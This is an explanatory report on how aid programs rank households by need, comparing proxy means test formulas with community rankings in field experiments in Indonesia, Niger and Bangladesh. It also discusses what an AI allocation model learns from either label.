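# Proxy scores or community judgment as the training target for systems that allocate aid

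## Why does choosing whom to help require a stand-in for need?

In social policy and humanitarian work, targeting means choosing who receives a benefit when there is too little for everyone in need. Governments target cash transfers, health insurance subsidies and scholarships, and relief agencies target food. Choosing requires some measure of need, but in most poor countries nobody can check the obvious one, a family's income, so officials rank people by something else. Two widely used substitutes are a statistical formula that predicts how much a household consumes and the judgment of neighbors about who is worse off. A computer system that learns to allocate aid from examples has to learn from some such ranking, and this report is about the choice between these two.

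Aid programs do not reach everyone who needs help. The World Food Programme, the United Nations food aid agency, plans to assist 91 million people in 2027, down from 103 million in 2026, because funding lags behind need, according to allAfrica's *4 Things to Know About WFP's 2027 Global Outlook* (2026). About 266 million people face acute hunger. "We're leaving people behind," Matthew Hollingworth, one of the agency's assistant executive directors, told journalists (Global Issues, *WFP plans to assist 91 million in 2027 as hunger crisis deepens*, 2026). Long-term programs also fall short. Three in four people in the poorest countries have no social protection, according to the World Bank's *State of Social Protection Report 2025*. *Efficiency, Legitimacy and Impacts of Targeting Methods* (Premand and Schnitzer, 2018) reports that 8.17 million people in Niger lived in poverty in 2014 and that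 the national cash transfer program had reached 100,000 households by 2018. Even at ten people to a household, the program had reached only about an eighth of the poor.

A program could give everyone an equal, smaller share without ranking anyone, but much of the money would then go to people who are not poor. Premand and Schnitzer estimate the difference from another team's simulations for nine African countries, with the poverty rate set at 20 percent and enough money to cover 20 percent of the population. Allocating the money with a well-calibrated formula cut the number of poor people by 23 percent, compared with 14.5 percent when the money was spread over everyone. The simulations ignore the cost of running either scheme. The formula has a modest advantage, but only if the program can tell who is poor.

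Rich countries usually decide who needs aid with a means test, in which a household qualifies if its income is below a threshold and tax or payroll records confirm the figure. Those records are missing where most people work informally, in casual labor, on small farms or in tiny unregistered firms. In 2024, 57.8 percent of the world's workers were in informal employment, and nearly nine in ten in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and employment*. *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers* (Hanna and Olken, 2018) cites estimates that 87.5 percent of employed people in Indonesia and 79 percent in Peru earn too little to owe income tax, so the state has no record of what they earn. India asks people to report their own income for some of its assistance, but most countries avoid this because people can easily lie about a number that nobody can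 verify.

### Two stand-ins and a benchmark

A proxy means test is a formula that predicts a household's consumption from traits that are easy to check, such as roof type, assets and family size. According to *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012), the test is based on the presumption that a family can hide its income from a government surveyor more easily than its possessions.

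In a community ranking, villagers or their delegates order households by need. Programs that use these rankings practice community-based targeting, on the presumption that a family can hide its wealth more easily from the government than from its neighbors.

Judging which list is better requires a third measure, usually per-capita consumption. This is a household's surveyed spending plus the value of the goods it produces for itself, divided by the number of people in it. Surveyors often find consumption easier to measure than income. Alatas and colleagues, who ran a field experiment with the Indonesian government, counted a household as poor if its consumption was below about two dollars per person per day, after adjusting for local prices.

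Ranking everyone directly by consumption would be difficult. Consumption figures come from research surveys of a sample of households, and Hanna and Olken point out that families in such surveys have no strong incentive to lie. They would have one if their answers decided who got paid. Collecting data household by household is also expensive. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) compiles figures showing that even the short questionnaire for a proxy means test costs a median of $13 per household in international dollars, and that the median registry of such data covers only 21 percent of a country's households. Programs therefore use consumption as a benchmark in a sample and rank all other households by stand-ins.

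Judging aid lists by consumption favors a proxy means test, because the test is built to predict consumption. Villagers who call a neighbor poor may have something broader in mind, such as how much the family could earn or how many dependents it supports. Before they had any results, Alatas and colleagues reasoned that if local ideas of welfare differ from the government's, the test may do best by the government's measure and the villagers by other measures. Comparing the two lists on consumption alone therefore can't show which is better in any wider sense.

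### Counting the mistakes

Most programs set a quota in advance for how many households in a place can receive the benefit. In the Indonesian experiment, the average neighborhood had 54 households, and about 30 percent of households got the money. Under a quota, whether a household receives the benefit depends on its rank among the others, whatever its absolute level of need. A quota also links the two possible mistakes, including a non-poor household and leaving out a poor one. The World Bank volume *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* explains that when the budget is too small for all the poor, each non-poor household on the list takes money that could have gone to a poor one.

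Suppose a village has 100 households, 30 of them poor, and an aid program has places for 30. If the program fills every place but misses 12 poor households, it must have given 12 places to households that are not poor.

| | Chosen | Not chosen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Not poor | 12 | 58 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Exclusion error is the share of poor households that the program leaves out, here 12 of 30, or 40 percent. The overall error rate is the share of all households on the wrong side of the decision, here 24 of 100, or 24 percent. Inclusion error measures how many non-poor households the program chooses, either as a share of all non-poor households (12 of 70, about 17 percent) or as a share of all chosen households (12 of 30, or 40 percent). Premand and Schnitzer note that both definitions are used in the literature, so a reader can't tell whether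 a program with an "inclusion error of 17 percent" did well without knowing the denominator.

Across all the selection methods in the Indonesian experiment, Alatas and colleagues found that 53 percent of poor households missed out, 20 percent of non-poor households got the transfer, and 32 percent of all households were misclassified. Because there were nearly twice as many non-poor households as poor ones, these figures imply that somewhat over two in five recipients were not poor.

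Error rates also depend on how many households are poor and how many a program covers, not just on how well it selects them. In an example from Premand and Schnitzer, a program covers exactly as many households as are poor but chooses them at random. If 20 percent of households are poor, 80 percent of the recipients are wrongly included, but that figure falls to 60 percent if 40 percent are poor, even though the selection is no better. An error rate therefore means little unless it is compared with the rate a random draw would produce in the same place. In the village above, a random draw would leave out 70 percent of the poor on average, compared with the program's 40 percent. In the Indonesian sample, where 35 percent of households were poor and 30 percent got the transfer, a random draw would have misclassified about 44 percent of all households, compared with the actual 32 percent.

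Program size causes a similar distortion. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* gives the example of an economy of ten people, four of them poor, with a program that can serve two. Even perfect selection leaves out half of the poor. Measured against the poverty line, a program that serves the two poorest people gets the same score as one that serves the two least poor of the four, with 50 percent exclusion error and no inclusion error. Measured against the poorest two, whom the program meant to reach, the first program has no errors and the second has 100 percent exclusion and inclusion error. The volume therefore advises evaluators to measure errors against the program's own eligibility threshold.

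One partial correction is to use the targeting differential, which is the share of the poor who receive the benefit minus the share of the non-poor who do. In the village, it is 60 minus 17, or 43 percentage points. The differential removes one of the two distortions because it averages zero when recipients are chosen at random, whatever the poverty rate. The other distortion remains because the differential can't reach its maximum of 100 when the program is too small to cover all the poor.

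All of these measures divide the population into two groups and ignore how far a household is from the line. A rank correlation instead measures how closely two complete orderings of the same households agree. It is 1 for identical orderings, around 0 for unrelated ones and -1 for opposite ones. In the Indonesian experiment, the average rank correlation between the lists that the methods produced and the households' consumption was 0.41, so the lists clearly agreed with consumption but still placed many households out of order.

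A rank correlation can penalize a ranking error equally whether or not it changes who gets aid. If a program can help the two poorest of five households, swapping the second and third poorest in the ranking changes who gets the money, while swapping the two richest does not. Under Spearman's formula, the most common one, both swaps lower the correlation from 1 to 0.9.

### What a model learns to reproduce

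Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues put the whole problem into one line. Let $x$ be what the planner can observe about a household, $y$ the outcome that the planner cares about, and $\alpha$ the share of households that the program can serve. A policy $\pi(x)$ gives the chance that a household with traits $x$ receives the benefit, and a utility function $u$ says how much good each decision does. The planner wants to solve

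$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[u(y,\pi(x))\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\pi(x)\right] \le \alpha .$$

The goal is to do the most good on average without serving more households than the budget allows. In the simplest poverty example, $y$ is consumption, and $u$ is 1 for every recipient below the poverty line and 0 for everyone else.

The planner does not know $y$ when deciding whom to help. The standard remedy is to fit a model that predicts $y$ from $x$, using households for which both are recorded, and then apply it to everyone else. The quantity the model is trained to predict is called the training target, or label. For a proxy means test, the label is surveyed consumption. Hanna and Olken, for instance, randomly split survey data on 263,705 Indonesian households into two halves, fitted a formula to consumption in one half, and compared its predictions with actual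 consumption in the other.

A model of this kind can go wrong in two ways, and the check on the second half catches only one of them, prediction error. Suppose a family's breadwinner has fallen ill and can't work, but the family still lives in a large house. Its consumption has collapsed, yet the formula scores it as comfortable because of the house. This error shows up as a gap between predicted and actual consumption, and better data might shrink it.

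The other failure does not show up when the model is tested. Suppose that a program exists to relieve hunger and that its model predicts consumption perfectly. Premand and Schnitzer cite evidence from several African countries that malnourished people do not necessarily live in the households with the lowest consumption, and other evidence that the same is true of seasonal food shortage. In the village of 100, suppose that 30 households are short of food but only 18 of them are among the 30 with the lowest consumption. The model selects the 30 lowest-consumption households, so its exclusion error measured against consumption is zero. But it misses 12 of the 30 households that are short of food, an exclusion error of 40 percent. More data or a better algorithm would not help, because the training and test households are both labeled by consumption. Someone outside that process has to notice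 that consumption is the wrong measure of hunger.

Even after planners choose a label, they have to specify the program's goal. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues simulated a cash program on survey data from 4,694 Ethiopian households, with consumption as the label throughout, and asked how a planner should divide money between surveying more households and paying more of them. When the goal was to reach as many poor households as possible, a typical program already divided its money about right. When the goal was to maximize total welfare gains, with a dollar worth more the poorer its recipient, the same program with the same households should have spent less on transfers and more on data.

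Either stand-in can serve as the training label for a new system, but the two define need differently. A model trained on proxy scores learns the formula's estimate of consumption, including its mistake about the family in the large house. A model trained on community rankings learns whatever criteria the villagers used, which may capture hardship more fully than any survey, or may include favors to the friends and relatives of local leaders. High accuracy on either label would not show whether the model had learned to recognize need or to reproduce these mistakes and favors. When an AI system allocates scarce aid, or advises the people who do, which signal should it learn from, and should it copy either?

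## How do a proxy formula and a village meeting each produce a list?

A proxy means test requires two rounds of data collection. Interviewers first measure consumption in a sample of households so that statisticians can derive a formula. Enumerators later give a short questionnaire to every household that the formula will rank. A community ranking requires a list of names and a few hours of the villagers' time. Experiments in Indonesia and Niger randomly assigned villages to these procedures, and they show how each list is produced and where errors arise.

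### Fitting the formula

Measuring consumption is slow because, as Premand and Schnitzer explain, interviewers have to list everything a household bought or produced for itself, over the past week for food and up to the past year for things like clothes. The same survey records traits that are quicker to check, such as the type of floor and toilet. Indonesia already had such surveys from 2007. For Alatas and colleagues' experiment, the government drew up 49 indicators covering the house, the household's belongings, its members, and the schooling and occupation of its head.

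The next step is a regression, which finds the weight for each trait that makes the predictions fit surveyed consumption as closely as possible:

$$\log c_i = a + b_1 x_{i1} + b_2 x_{i2} + \dots + b_K x_{iK} + e_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the per-capita consumption of household $i$, the $x$'s are its traits, the $b$'s are the weights, $a$ is a constant, and $e_i$ is whatever the traits do not explain. Because the formula predicts the logarithm of consumption, a weight of 0.10 means about 10 percent more consumption, whether the household is rich or poor.

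Traits that predict poverty in one place may not do so in another, so the Indonesian government fitted a separate equation for each district. It ran each regression with all the candidate traits, dropped those whose weights could easily have arisen by chance, and ran it again with the rest. Alatas and colleagues print the twelve resulting formulas in an appendix. In the city of Makassar, a private toilet raises a household's predicted consumption per person by 15 percent, cooking with something other than firewood raises it by 21 percent, and going from four members to five lowers it by 14 percent. A private toilet raises the prediction by only 3 percent in the district of Enrekang but by 20 percent in Pematang Siantar. A concrete or corrugated roof raises it in seven districts and lowers it in four.

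Enumerators then go door to door and record only the traits. A computer applies the district's weights to calculate each household's score, which is its predicted consumption. In the Indonesian experiment, the government selected the lowest-scoring households in each neighborhood until it had filled the quota. Some other countries use a fixed cutoff, and any household that scores below it qualifies.

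Niger's test followed the same steps. Statisticians built the formula from a 2011 national survey that visited households in both the lean season and the harvest season, and fitted it to the average of the two. The later census used a two-page questionnaire that took about half an hour. Between August and November 2015, enumerators completed it with 54,051 households in 318 villages.

Newer versions replace the regression with machine learning. Gonzales Martinez and Cooray (2025), in *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning*, trained models on Indonesian survey data to predict which households fall below a 40 percent poverty threshold. When they added information about which districts border each other, the share of poor households the models missed fell from 28 to 20 percent. But the label was still surveyed consumption, so models like these learn the same target as the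 older formulas and predict it more accurately.

### How much the score explains

Across the twelve Indonesian districts, the formulas explained an average of 48% of the variation in log consumption (an R-squared of 0.48). In this kind of regression, the correlation between predicted and surveyed values is the square root of R-squared, or about 0.69. R-squared ranged from 0.28 for the weakest district formula (a correlation of 0.53) to 0.61 for the strongest (a correlation of 0.78). These figures measure the fit to the households that the statisticians used to choose the weights, and a formula usually does somewhat worse on new ones.

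Part of the unexplained half comes from errors in the consumption survey, because people forget purchases and the week of the interview may have been unusual. The rest comes from real differences that the formula misses because the households look alike on the questionnaire.

A formula that leaves this much variation unexplained makes predictions that bunch toward the average. For each household, it predicts roughly the average consumption of all households with the same traits, which always include some that are better off than the poorest. With an R-squared of 0.48, a household's predicted distance from the average, measured in logs, is on average 48 percent of its true distance. For a household that consumes 30 percent as much as a typical one, the formula would predict about 56 percent as much. For one that consumes three times as much, it would predict about 1.7 times as much. Premand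 and Schnitzer note that proxy formulas usually predict the living standards of the poorest badly.

The harm from this bunching depends on the selection rule. If the program helps everyone whose predicted consumption is below the poverty line, bunching puts many poor households' predictions above the line, so the program excludes them. If the program fills a quota from the bottom of the list, bunching alone does no harm because it doesn't change the order of the scores. The harm then comes from scatter in the scores, since households with the same consumption can receive quite different scores.

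### Two households with the same score

Two hypothetical families of five live on the same street in Makassar. Both have a brick house, a private toilet and a gas stove, and both fathers drive delivery vans. Each family consumes 600,000 rupiah per person per month. In March one father falls ill and stops working, and by May his family's consumption has dropped to 250,000 per person. That is well below the average poverty line in the Indonesian experiment, which was about 320,000.

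In June, the enumerator records the same answers for both families. Their houses, belongings and number of children have not changed, and the sick man still gives driving as his occupation. If the formula predicts 550,000 for a household with these answers, both families get that score and neither gets aid.

Refitting the formula would not separate the two families, because their answers are the same. The survey sample contains households with these traits whose earners are healthy and others whose earners are ill, and the regression predicts something close to their average. A more flexible algorithm would estimate that average more accurately, but it would still give both families the same score. Only a new question could distinguish them. The government could ask about illness, but illness is easy to claim and hard to verify on the doorstep, so officials prefer to ask about things they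 can see, such as toilets. If the sick man's family eventually sells the stove, its score will fall once someone surveys the household again.

Premand and Schnitzer's data from Niger give a rough measure of how much this matters. They counted the shocks that each household reported for the previous year, including drought, floods, pests, illness and deaths in the family. For each additional standard deviation of shocks, the risk that a household was wrongly left out rose by 5 percentage points more in villages that used the formula than in villages where committees chose. The difference is modest, and they caution that households' own reports can be biased and partly reflect how well a household coped.

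### Old data and strategic answers

A proxy means test can go out of date because the economy changes or because households do. A television that marked a household as comfortable ten years ago may mean little today, so the formula's weights become less accurate. Households' answers also become outdated as people marry, build, sell and fall ill. Premand and Schnitzer tested the first problem by re-estimating Niger's 2011 weights on survey data from late 2015, and the new weights did not significantly reduce inclusion errors. But Niger had just collected fresh answers from every household, so this result does not show how a program that relies on an old census would perform. Indonesia conducts its targeting census only every three or four years (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020, *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*), so a family that loses its earner a month after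 the enumerator leaves may wait years for a new score.

Even recent answers contain mistakes. Two surveys in Niger asked many of the same households similar questions within a few months of each other, and the resulting scores often differed substantially. Premand and Schnitzer estimate that these differences added at most 6 percentage points to inclusion errors. The differences looked random and showed no link to how well off a household was, so there was little sign that better-off households were understating their belongings to qualify.

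Colombia had a much worse experience. From 1994, its municipalities interviewed poor and middle-income households and gave each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families at or below 47 qualified for subsidized health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the software, but the municipalities processed the answers. Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the scoring algorithm to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined records for about 18 million urban residents and found that from 1998 on, far more people scored just below 47 than just above it. The gap grew over the following years. Household surveys from 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to cheat, showed no such gap.

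When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched the originals, so whoever cheated had usually changed the answers and let the software calculate the score. They also looked for towns where unusually many families gave almost identical answers in the same month. This search found about 415,000 people, 97 percent of whom scored below 47. One municipality recorded interviews with roughly 45,000 people from different neighborhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. The break at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were closer.

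The 45,000 matching questionnaires point to officials more than to respondents, since a family acting alone could hardly have produced them. Camacho and Conover also mention families hiding their belongings or borrowing other people's children for the interview, but only as anecdotes.

Most governments keep the weights secret to prevent this, although people can still guess from the questions which belongings count. Banerjee and colleagues tested whether people act on such guesses. In Indonesia's 2015 targeting census, which covered 25 million households, the government asked about flat-screen televisions in a randomly chosen half of the provinces and about the number of rooms in the others. Six months later, in a separate national survey, households in the provinces asked about televisions were 15 percent less likely to report owning a flat-screen. Retailers' figures showed no drop in television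 sales, and Banerjee and colleagues estimate that at least 96 percent of the decline was a change in what people told the interviewer. After another year the difference had disappeared. Similar questions about mobile phone SIM cards had no detectable effect.

It is reassuring that people did not go without televisions in order to look poor, but the results raise a concern about the data. Reported television ownership fell in Susenas, a survey that had no role in deciding who got aid. The Susenas series did, however, supply data for the formulas in the earlier Indonesian experiment. If people underreport their possessions in Susenas, errors enter the data that statisticians use to set the weights, as well as the questionnaires of people hoping for aid.

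### Cards on a string

In the Indonesian villages that used a community ranking, a facilitator agreed on a meeting date with the neighborhood head and went door to door encouraging people to come. On average, 45 percent of households attended. The facilitator displayed a list of all the households and asked people to correct it. The facilitator also spent 15 minutes helping the group describe, without an official definition of poverty, what distinguishes poor families from wealthy ones in their neighborhood.

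Then the facilitator hung a string from wall to wall, with one end marked "poorest" and the other "most well-off," and took out a shuffled stack of cards, each with the name of a household. The group decided which of the first two households was better off, and the facilitator hung their cards in that order. The group then compared the third household with those two, the facilitator hung its card, and so on through the stack.

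Once at least ten cards were on the string, the facilitator compared each new card with the middle one first, because comparing it with every card would have taken too long. If the group judged the new household better off, the next comparison was with the card three-quarters of the way up, and each further answer roughly halved the remaining range. The last of 54 households has 54 possible places, so placing it takes about six comparisons. Placing all 54 takes up to 261. The ranking took 1.68 hours on average, which leaves less than half a minute for each comparison.

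At the end, the facilitator read the full ranking aloud so that people could object. Neither the facilitator nor the villagers knew the quota during the meeting. They knew only that every household below a preset cutoff would get the money and that the government would not change their ranking.

In a third group of villages, which used a hybrid method, government enumerators visited the households at the bottom of the string, one and a half times as many as the quota allowed, and the proxy formula chose the recipients from among them. The hybrid had the highest administrative costs, at $166 per village, compared with $146 for the formula alone and $65 for the meeting alone. Including the value of the villagers' time raises the cost of the meeting to $110 and that of the formula to $153.

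A finished string of cards shows who is poorer than whom, but not by how much. The gap between two neighboring cards could be a few rupiah or half a family's income. The rankings also don't show whether the tenth-poorest household in one village is poorer than the tenth-poorest in the next, so each village's quota has to come from an outside source. A proxy score estimates consumption, so officials can use it to compare households from different villages on the same scale. Niger used its proxy formula to set the quotas for all the villages in its experiment, including those where villagers chose the recipients.

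### Three committees and private ratings

In Niger, a village assembly chose three committees to rank households instead of ranking them in an open meeting. Each committee had five people: one was made up of local leaders, one of women who were not leaders, and one of men and women who were not leaders. The assembly was supposed to pick people whom the village trusted and who knew most of its residents.

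Each of the three committees worked separately. Its members first agreed on what marks a household with a low, medium or high capacity to meet its basic needs throughout the year. A facilitator then read out the household cards in random order, and the members placed each one on a long board with red, yellow and green sections. The organizers converted each committee's ranks to a common scale, dropped any rank more than two standard deviations from the other two for that household, and averaged the rest. The households with the lowest averages filled the quota.

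If the three committees make independent mistakes of similar size, averaging their rankings makes the typical error about 42 percent smaller than in a single committee's ranking. The gain shrinks as their mistakes overlap. If all three believe that a family still receives money from a son in the city, but he stopped sending it last year, averaging does not correct the mistake. Averaging also limits how far a single committee can push a favored household down the list.

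Researchers can avoid the meeting by collecting peer ratings, in which each person judges the neighbors in private. Before the Indonesian meetings, interviewers asked the head of each neighborhood and eight randomly chosen households to rank the others in the sample from poorest to richest. Alatas and colleagues then averaged the villagers' answers. In private, nobody has to contradict a powerful neighbor, and respondents can say "I don't know." The researcher can also see how much people disagree, which a consensus ranking hides. The averaged villagers' ratings and the heads' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.75, so people in the same neighborhood broadly agreed about who was poor. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because neighbors who judge by the same visible signs will make the same mistakes.

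### Errors late in the meeting

Rankings may get worse as people tire of going through a long stack of cards. Because the facilitators shuffled the cards, Alatas and colleagues could compare households that came up early with those that came up late. In villages where the community's ranking was final, the last household was 5.6 percentage points more likely to be misclassified than the first. A gap that large would appear about 11 percent of the time even if the order made no difference, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The additional mistakes mostly put better-off households on the beneficiary list.

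Tiredness may not fully explain the errors. The error rate climbed steeply within the first fifth of the ranking, or about the first 11 cards in an average neighborhood, and people are unlikely to be worn out by then. At about that point, the facilitator switched to comparing new cards with the middle one. Mistakes matter more with this shortcut, because a wrong answer to the first comparison puts a household in the wrong half of the string, where it stays unless someone objects during the final reading.

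In Niger, where the committees sorted cards on a board, errors rose only after about the fiftieth household. Inclusion errors were about 5 percentage points higher from then on, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### What neighbors know about each other

The main argument for asking villagers is that they know things a questionnaire misses, but how much they know varies from household to household. In Niger, Premand and Schnitzer asked each surveyed household to rank the 11 others sampled in its village and recorded which ones it said it did not know. On average, 73 percent of the others knew a given household. When deciding alone, each of the three committees was considerably more likely to leave out a poor household by mistake if fewer villagers knew that household, with exclusion rates rising by 32 to 38 percent. This difference disappeared in the averaged ranking,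 probably because a family unknown to the leaders may be familiar to the women's committee.

People can know a family well without knowing how it is doing this month. Trachtman, Permana and Sahadewo (2025), in *How much do our neighbors really know?*, tested whether people can tell when their neighbors have fallen on hard times, which a proxy formula misses. In *Are our neighbors really that nosy?*, Trachtman describes an earlier stage of the project. The participants were 300 families in ten rice-farming communities in Central Java, each with 50 to 70 households, where one would expect neighbors to be well informed. When shown the names of 20 random families from their own community, participants said they knew an average of 13 very well.

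The interviewers asked each participant whether three other families had recently suffered a setback such as a poor harvest or a death. In 43 percent of cases the participant did not know. Those who answered did no better than chance at identifying the families that had reported a setback. Participants also ranked ten neighbors by food spending per person, need for extra money and wealth in assets, and were paid more the closer their rankings came to the families' own survey answers. The rankings matched the survey poorly on all three measures, though the match was best for assets.

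In a separate task, participants ranked the same ten families from poorest to richest, knowing that some of those at the bottom would receive a dollar. These rankings correlated at 0.89 with the participants' own rankings by assets, and participants explained their choices mostly by who owned land. Under this procedure, the sick van driver's family in Makassar would probably have fared no better than under the formula, since its neighbors would have judged it by the same house.

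Evidence from ten similar communities in one part of Java isn't conclusive, and some of the mismatch may come from errors in the families' survey answers. The committees in Niger did slightly better than the formula at reaching households hit by shocks. In the larger Indonesian experiment, Alatas and colleagues found that villagers' private rankings contained some information about consumption that the proxy score lacked. When two households had the same proxy rank, neighbors tended to give a higher rank to the one that consumed more. The effect was small, about 0.13 of a rank for each rank of difference in consumption. These findings are compatible if neighbors mostly know long-standing facts, such as which family has always struggled or who has prosperous relatives, and know little about what has happened in the past few months.

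Recent news may be scarce partly because of how it spreads. *Network Structure and the Aggregation of Information* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2016) mapped social ties in 631 Indonesian villages and compared them with how accurately people ranked their neighbors. People with more connections ranked others more accurately. People in general were more accurate about households close to them in the network and more often said they did not know about distant ones. These are correlations, and well-connected people may differ from others in ways that also make them better judges.

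To explain the pattern, Alatas and colleagues built a model in which each household's wealth keeps changing and news about it picks up errors as it passes from person to person. The model fits the data best when each step adds an error with a variance of about 10 percent of the variance in wealth between households. After four steps, the accumulated error variance is close to 40 percent of the variance in wealth, and people in the model stop passing the news on. A report that reaches the other side of the village may therefore be both inaccurate and out of date. People in the model also treat reports that arrive by different routes as independent, even when they share a source, so they give too much weight to a rumor repeated by three neighbors.

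The model predicts that news spreads better in some villages than in others, depending on the pattern of ties. Alatas and colleagues checked this against the lists from the earlier experiment and found that community rankings came closer to villagers' reports of their own poverty where the model predicted that news would spread well. The same ranking procedure can therefore produce a more reliable list in one village than in another. A household with few ties is at a particular disadvantage when a small group does the ranking.

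## Which method finds the poorest households?

Comparing existing aid programs is an unreliable way to find out which method reaches the poorest households. Coady, Grosh and Hoddinott reviewed 111 antipoverty programs in 2004 and found that proxy means tests and community selection sent about the same share of resources to the poorest 40 percent. But governments often use community selection where the state is weak, as Alatas and colleagues point out, and a proxy means test would have worked poorly there too. Many small community projects also never report their results, so the review may have covered the better-run ones. The experiments in Indonesia and Niger avoid both problems because the researchers assigned methods to villages at random.

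### A small gap in Indonesia

Alatas and colleagues randomly assigned 640 neighborhoods in three provinces to three methods: 209 to the proxy means test, 214 to the community ranking and 217 to the hybrid method. Before anyone mentioned the experiment, a separate survey firm measured consumption in about nine households per neighborhood, on average 44 days before the selection. Each chosen household received a single payment of 30,000 rupiah (about $3), slightly more than a laborer's daily wage.

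The proxy means test misclassified 30 percent of households. The community ranking misclassified 3.1 percentage points more, and the hybrid 2.9 points more. The evidence for a difference is only moderate, because gaps this large would appear 5 to 10 percent of the time if all three methods were equally accurate.

To see where the extra mistakes fell, the team split the poor and the non-poor into halves by consumption.

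| Group | Misclassified by proxy means test | Community ranking | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 13% | +2.8 points | +2.0 points |
| Middle income | 23% | +6.7 points | +5.2 points |
| Near poor | 55% | +4.9 points | +3.1 points |
| Very poor | 48% | −1.3 points | −0.8 points |

Only the middle-income differences are statistically significant. The villagers' extra mistakes were therefore mostly to include families somewhat above the line. The three methods did about equally well for the very poor, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a difference of several points in either direction. Recipients' average consumption was also similar under all three methods. The community lists included more families just over the line, but also more living on less than a dollar a day.

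A three-point gap matters only if it changes how much a program reduces poverty. Alatas and colleagues simulated a program that pays each recipient household 100,000 rupiah a month, the size of Indonesia's national cash transfer. The simulated program cut the poverty rate from 33.9 percent to 31.5 percent with the proxy means test and to 32.0 percent with either of the other methods. Under a lower poverty line, the rate fell from 15.6 percent to 13.7 percent with the community ranking and 14.0 percent with the proxy. None of these differences between methods was statistically significant. Raising the payment to 500,000 rupiah cut the main poverty rate to about 24 or 25 percent under every method, so the size of the transfer mattered far more than the choice of method.

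The design did put the proxy means test at one disadvantage. The researchers fixed each neighborhood's quota in advance under all three methods, but a government with proxy scores could move aid slots from richer neighborhoods to poorer ones. Alatas and colleagues estimate that, with this flexibility, the proxy means test would have beaten the community methods by 6 percentage points.

The hybrid was no more accurate than the meeting alone, although it should have combined the strengths of both methods. One likely reason is that the formula could correct mistakes only within the shortlist. If people at the meeting ranked a poor family as too well off for the shortlist, no enumerator visited it.

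The hybrid was also the most expensive method. In the experiment, about 16 households per neighborhood received $3 each, roughly $49 in all. Even the meeting, the cheapest method at $65 per village, cost more than the money it allocated. A real program would spread the cost over many payments. If it chose recipients once a year, selection would cost 7,000 rupiah per recipient per month with the proxy means test, 3,100 with the meeting and 8,000 with the hybrid. Deducting these costs from the simulated transfer did not change the pattern of results.

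Before seeing any data, the researchers expected meetings to do relatively worse in towns, where people may not know their neighbors, and relatively better where many households are related. They found no significant difference in overall error for either factor, or between more and less equal neighborhoods.

### Niger's committees and the consumption gap

The program in Niger paid much more, 10,000 CFA francs (about $17) a month for 24 months. Premand and Schnitzer randomly assigned 105 villages to a proxy means test, 104 to the three committees and 109 to a second formula that predicts food insecurity instead of consumption. The second formula's label is a score for how often a household ate various kinds of food in the past week, measured in the lean season before the harvest.

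Households chosen by the proxy means test consumed an average of 104,000 francs per person per year, compared with 119,000 for those chosen by the committees and 114,000 for those chosen by the food formula. The gap between the proxy means test and the committees is 13 percent, according to the 2021 article. Premand and Schnitzer's 2018 working paper puts it at 15 percent, but the averages in its table also give 13. The 15 percent figure looks like a difference of 15,000 francs written as a percentage.

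The committees look worse when households are compared within villages. Where the proxy means test was used, recipients consumed 30,000 francs less per person than non-recipients. Where committees chose, the difference was only 4,000 francs, which could easily be chance, and 85 percent of both groups were below the national poverty line. Measured by consumption, the committees did barely better than a lottery. Still, their choices were not random, since recipients had less livestock, fewer assets, lower incomes and smaller food stocks than other households in the village.

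The averages are a safer guide than the error rates, which are harder to interpret because they seem to differ between the published article and the working paper. In the article, 39 percent of the recipients chosen by the proxy means test and 42 percent of those chosen by the committees were above the program's consumption cutoff, which is not a significant difference. But in a working paper table, 50 percent of the proxy's recipients and 42 percent of the committees' were below the cutoff, which would mean inclusion errors of 50 and 58 percent. The discrepancy may arise because one count is of people and the other of households.

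On most other measures, including assets, livestock, income and food security, Premand and Schnitzer found no significant difference between the proxy's recipients and the committees'. Severe stunting was somewhat more common among children in households chosen by the proxy means test, 27 percent compared with 21, but the evidence for that gap is weak. The food formula did no better at finding households short of food, but this wasn't a fair test. Delays pushed the survey into the harvest and the weeks after it, when the households that go hungry are often different from those that go hungry in the lean season.

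Households in these villages are hard to tell apart because most people are poor and consumption is spread very evenly. If the area were a country, it would be among the most equal in the world. Before the committees did their work, the program had used the formula to remove the roughly 7 percent of households with the highest proxy scores. The researchers found that this filter made no difference to the main results.

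Costs were also closer than in Indonesia, at about $6.80 per household for either formula and $5.40 for the committees. The committees' figure is a lower bound because they used a household list that the census had already produced. Niger's budget was a larger obstacle than its choice of method. The program could cover about 43 percent of households in an area where 85 percent were poor, so even perfect selection would have left out about half of the poor.

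### Every method on the same households in Bangladesh

*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) applied each method to the same 5,006 households, rather than assigning methods to villages at random, and compared the resulting lists with surveyed consumption. The households were in 180 neighborhoods of Cox's Bazar, a district in southern Bangladesh. The study accompanied a program in which the charity GiveDirectly aimed to give cash to the poorest 21 percent of households.

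For the community ranking, 12 to 25 people from each neighborhood, or from each section of a large one, arranged cards on a string. They knew that the poorest fifth would receive a payment of about $9. The proxy means test used 45 traits. The team also tested a model that predicts consumption from mobile phone records and requires neither a meeting nor a doorstep interview with each applicant.

The phone model works much like a proxy means test, but with different traits. With the households' consent, all four mobile operators used five months of call, text and data records to calculate 1,578 statistics for each phone number, such as how many different people the owner called, how much credit the owner added at a time and which cell towers the phone connected to. Because the operators ran the calculations themselves, the researchers never saw the raw records. The researchers then matched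 the statistics to surveyed consumption and trained a model made up of many small decision trees to predict the logarithm of that consumption. Even the most informative statistic, the average amount of credit added, had a correlation of only 0.19 with consumption.

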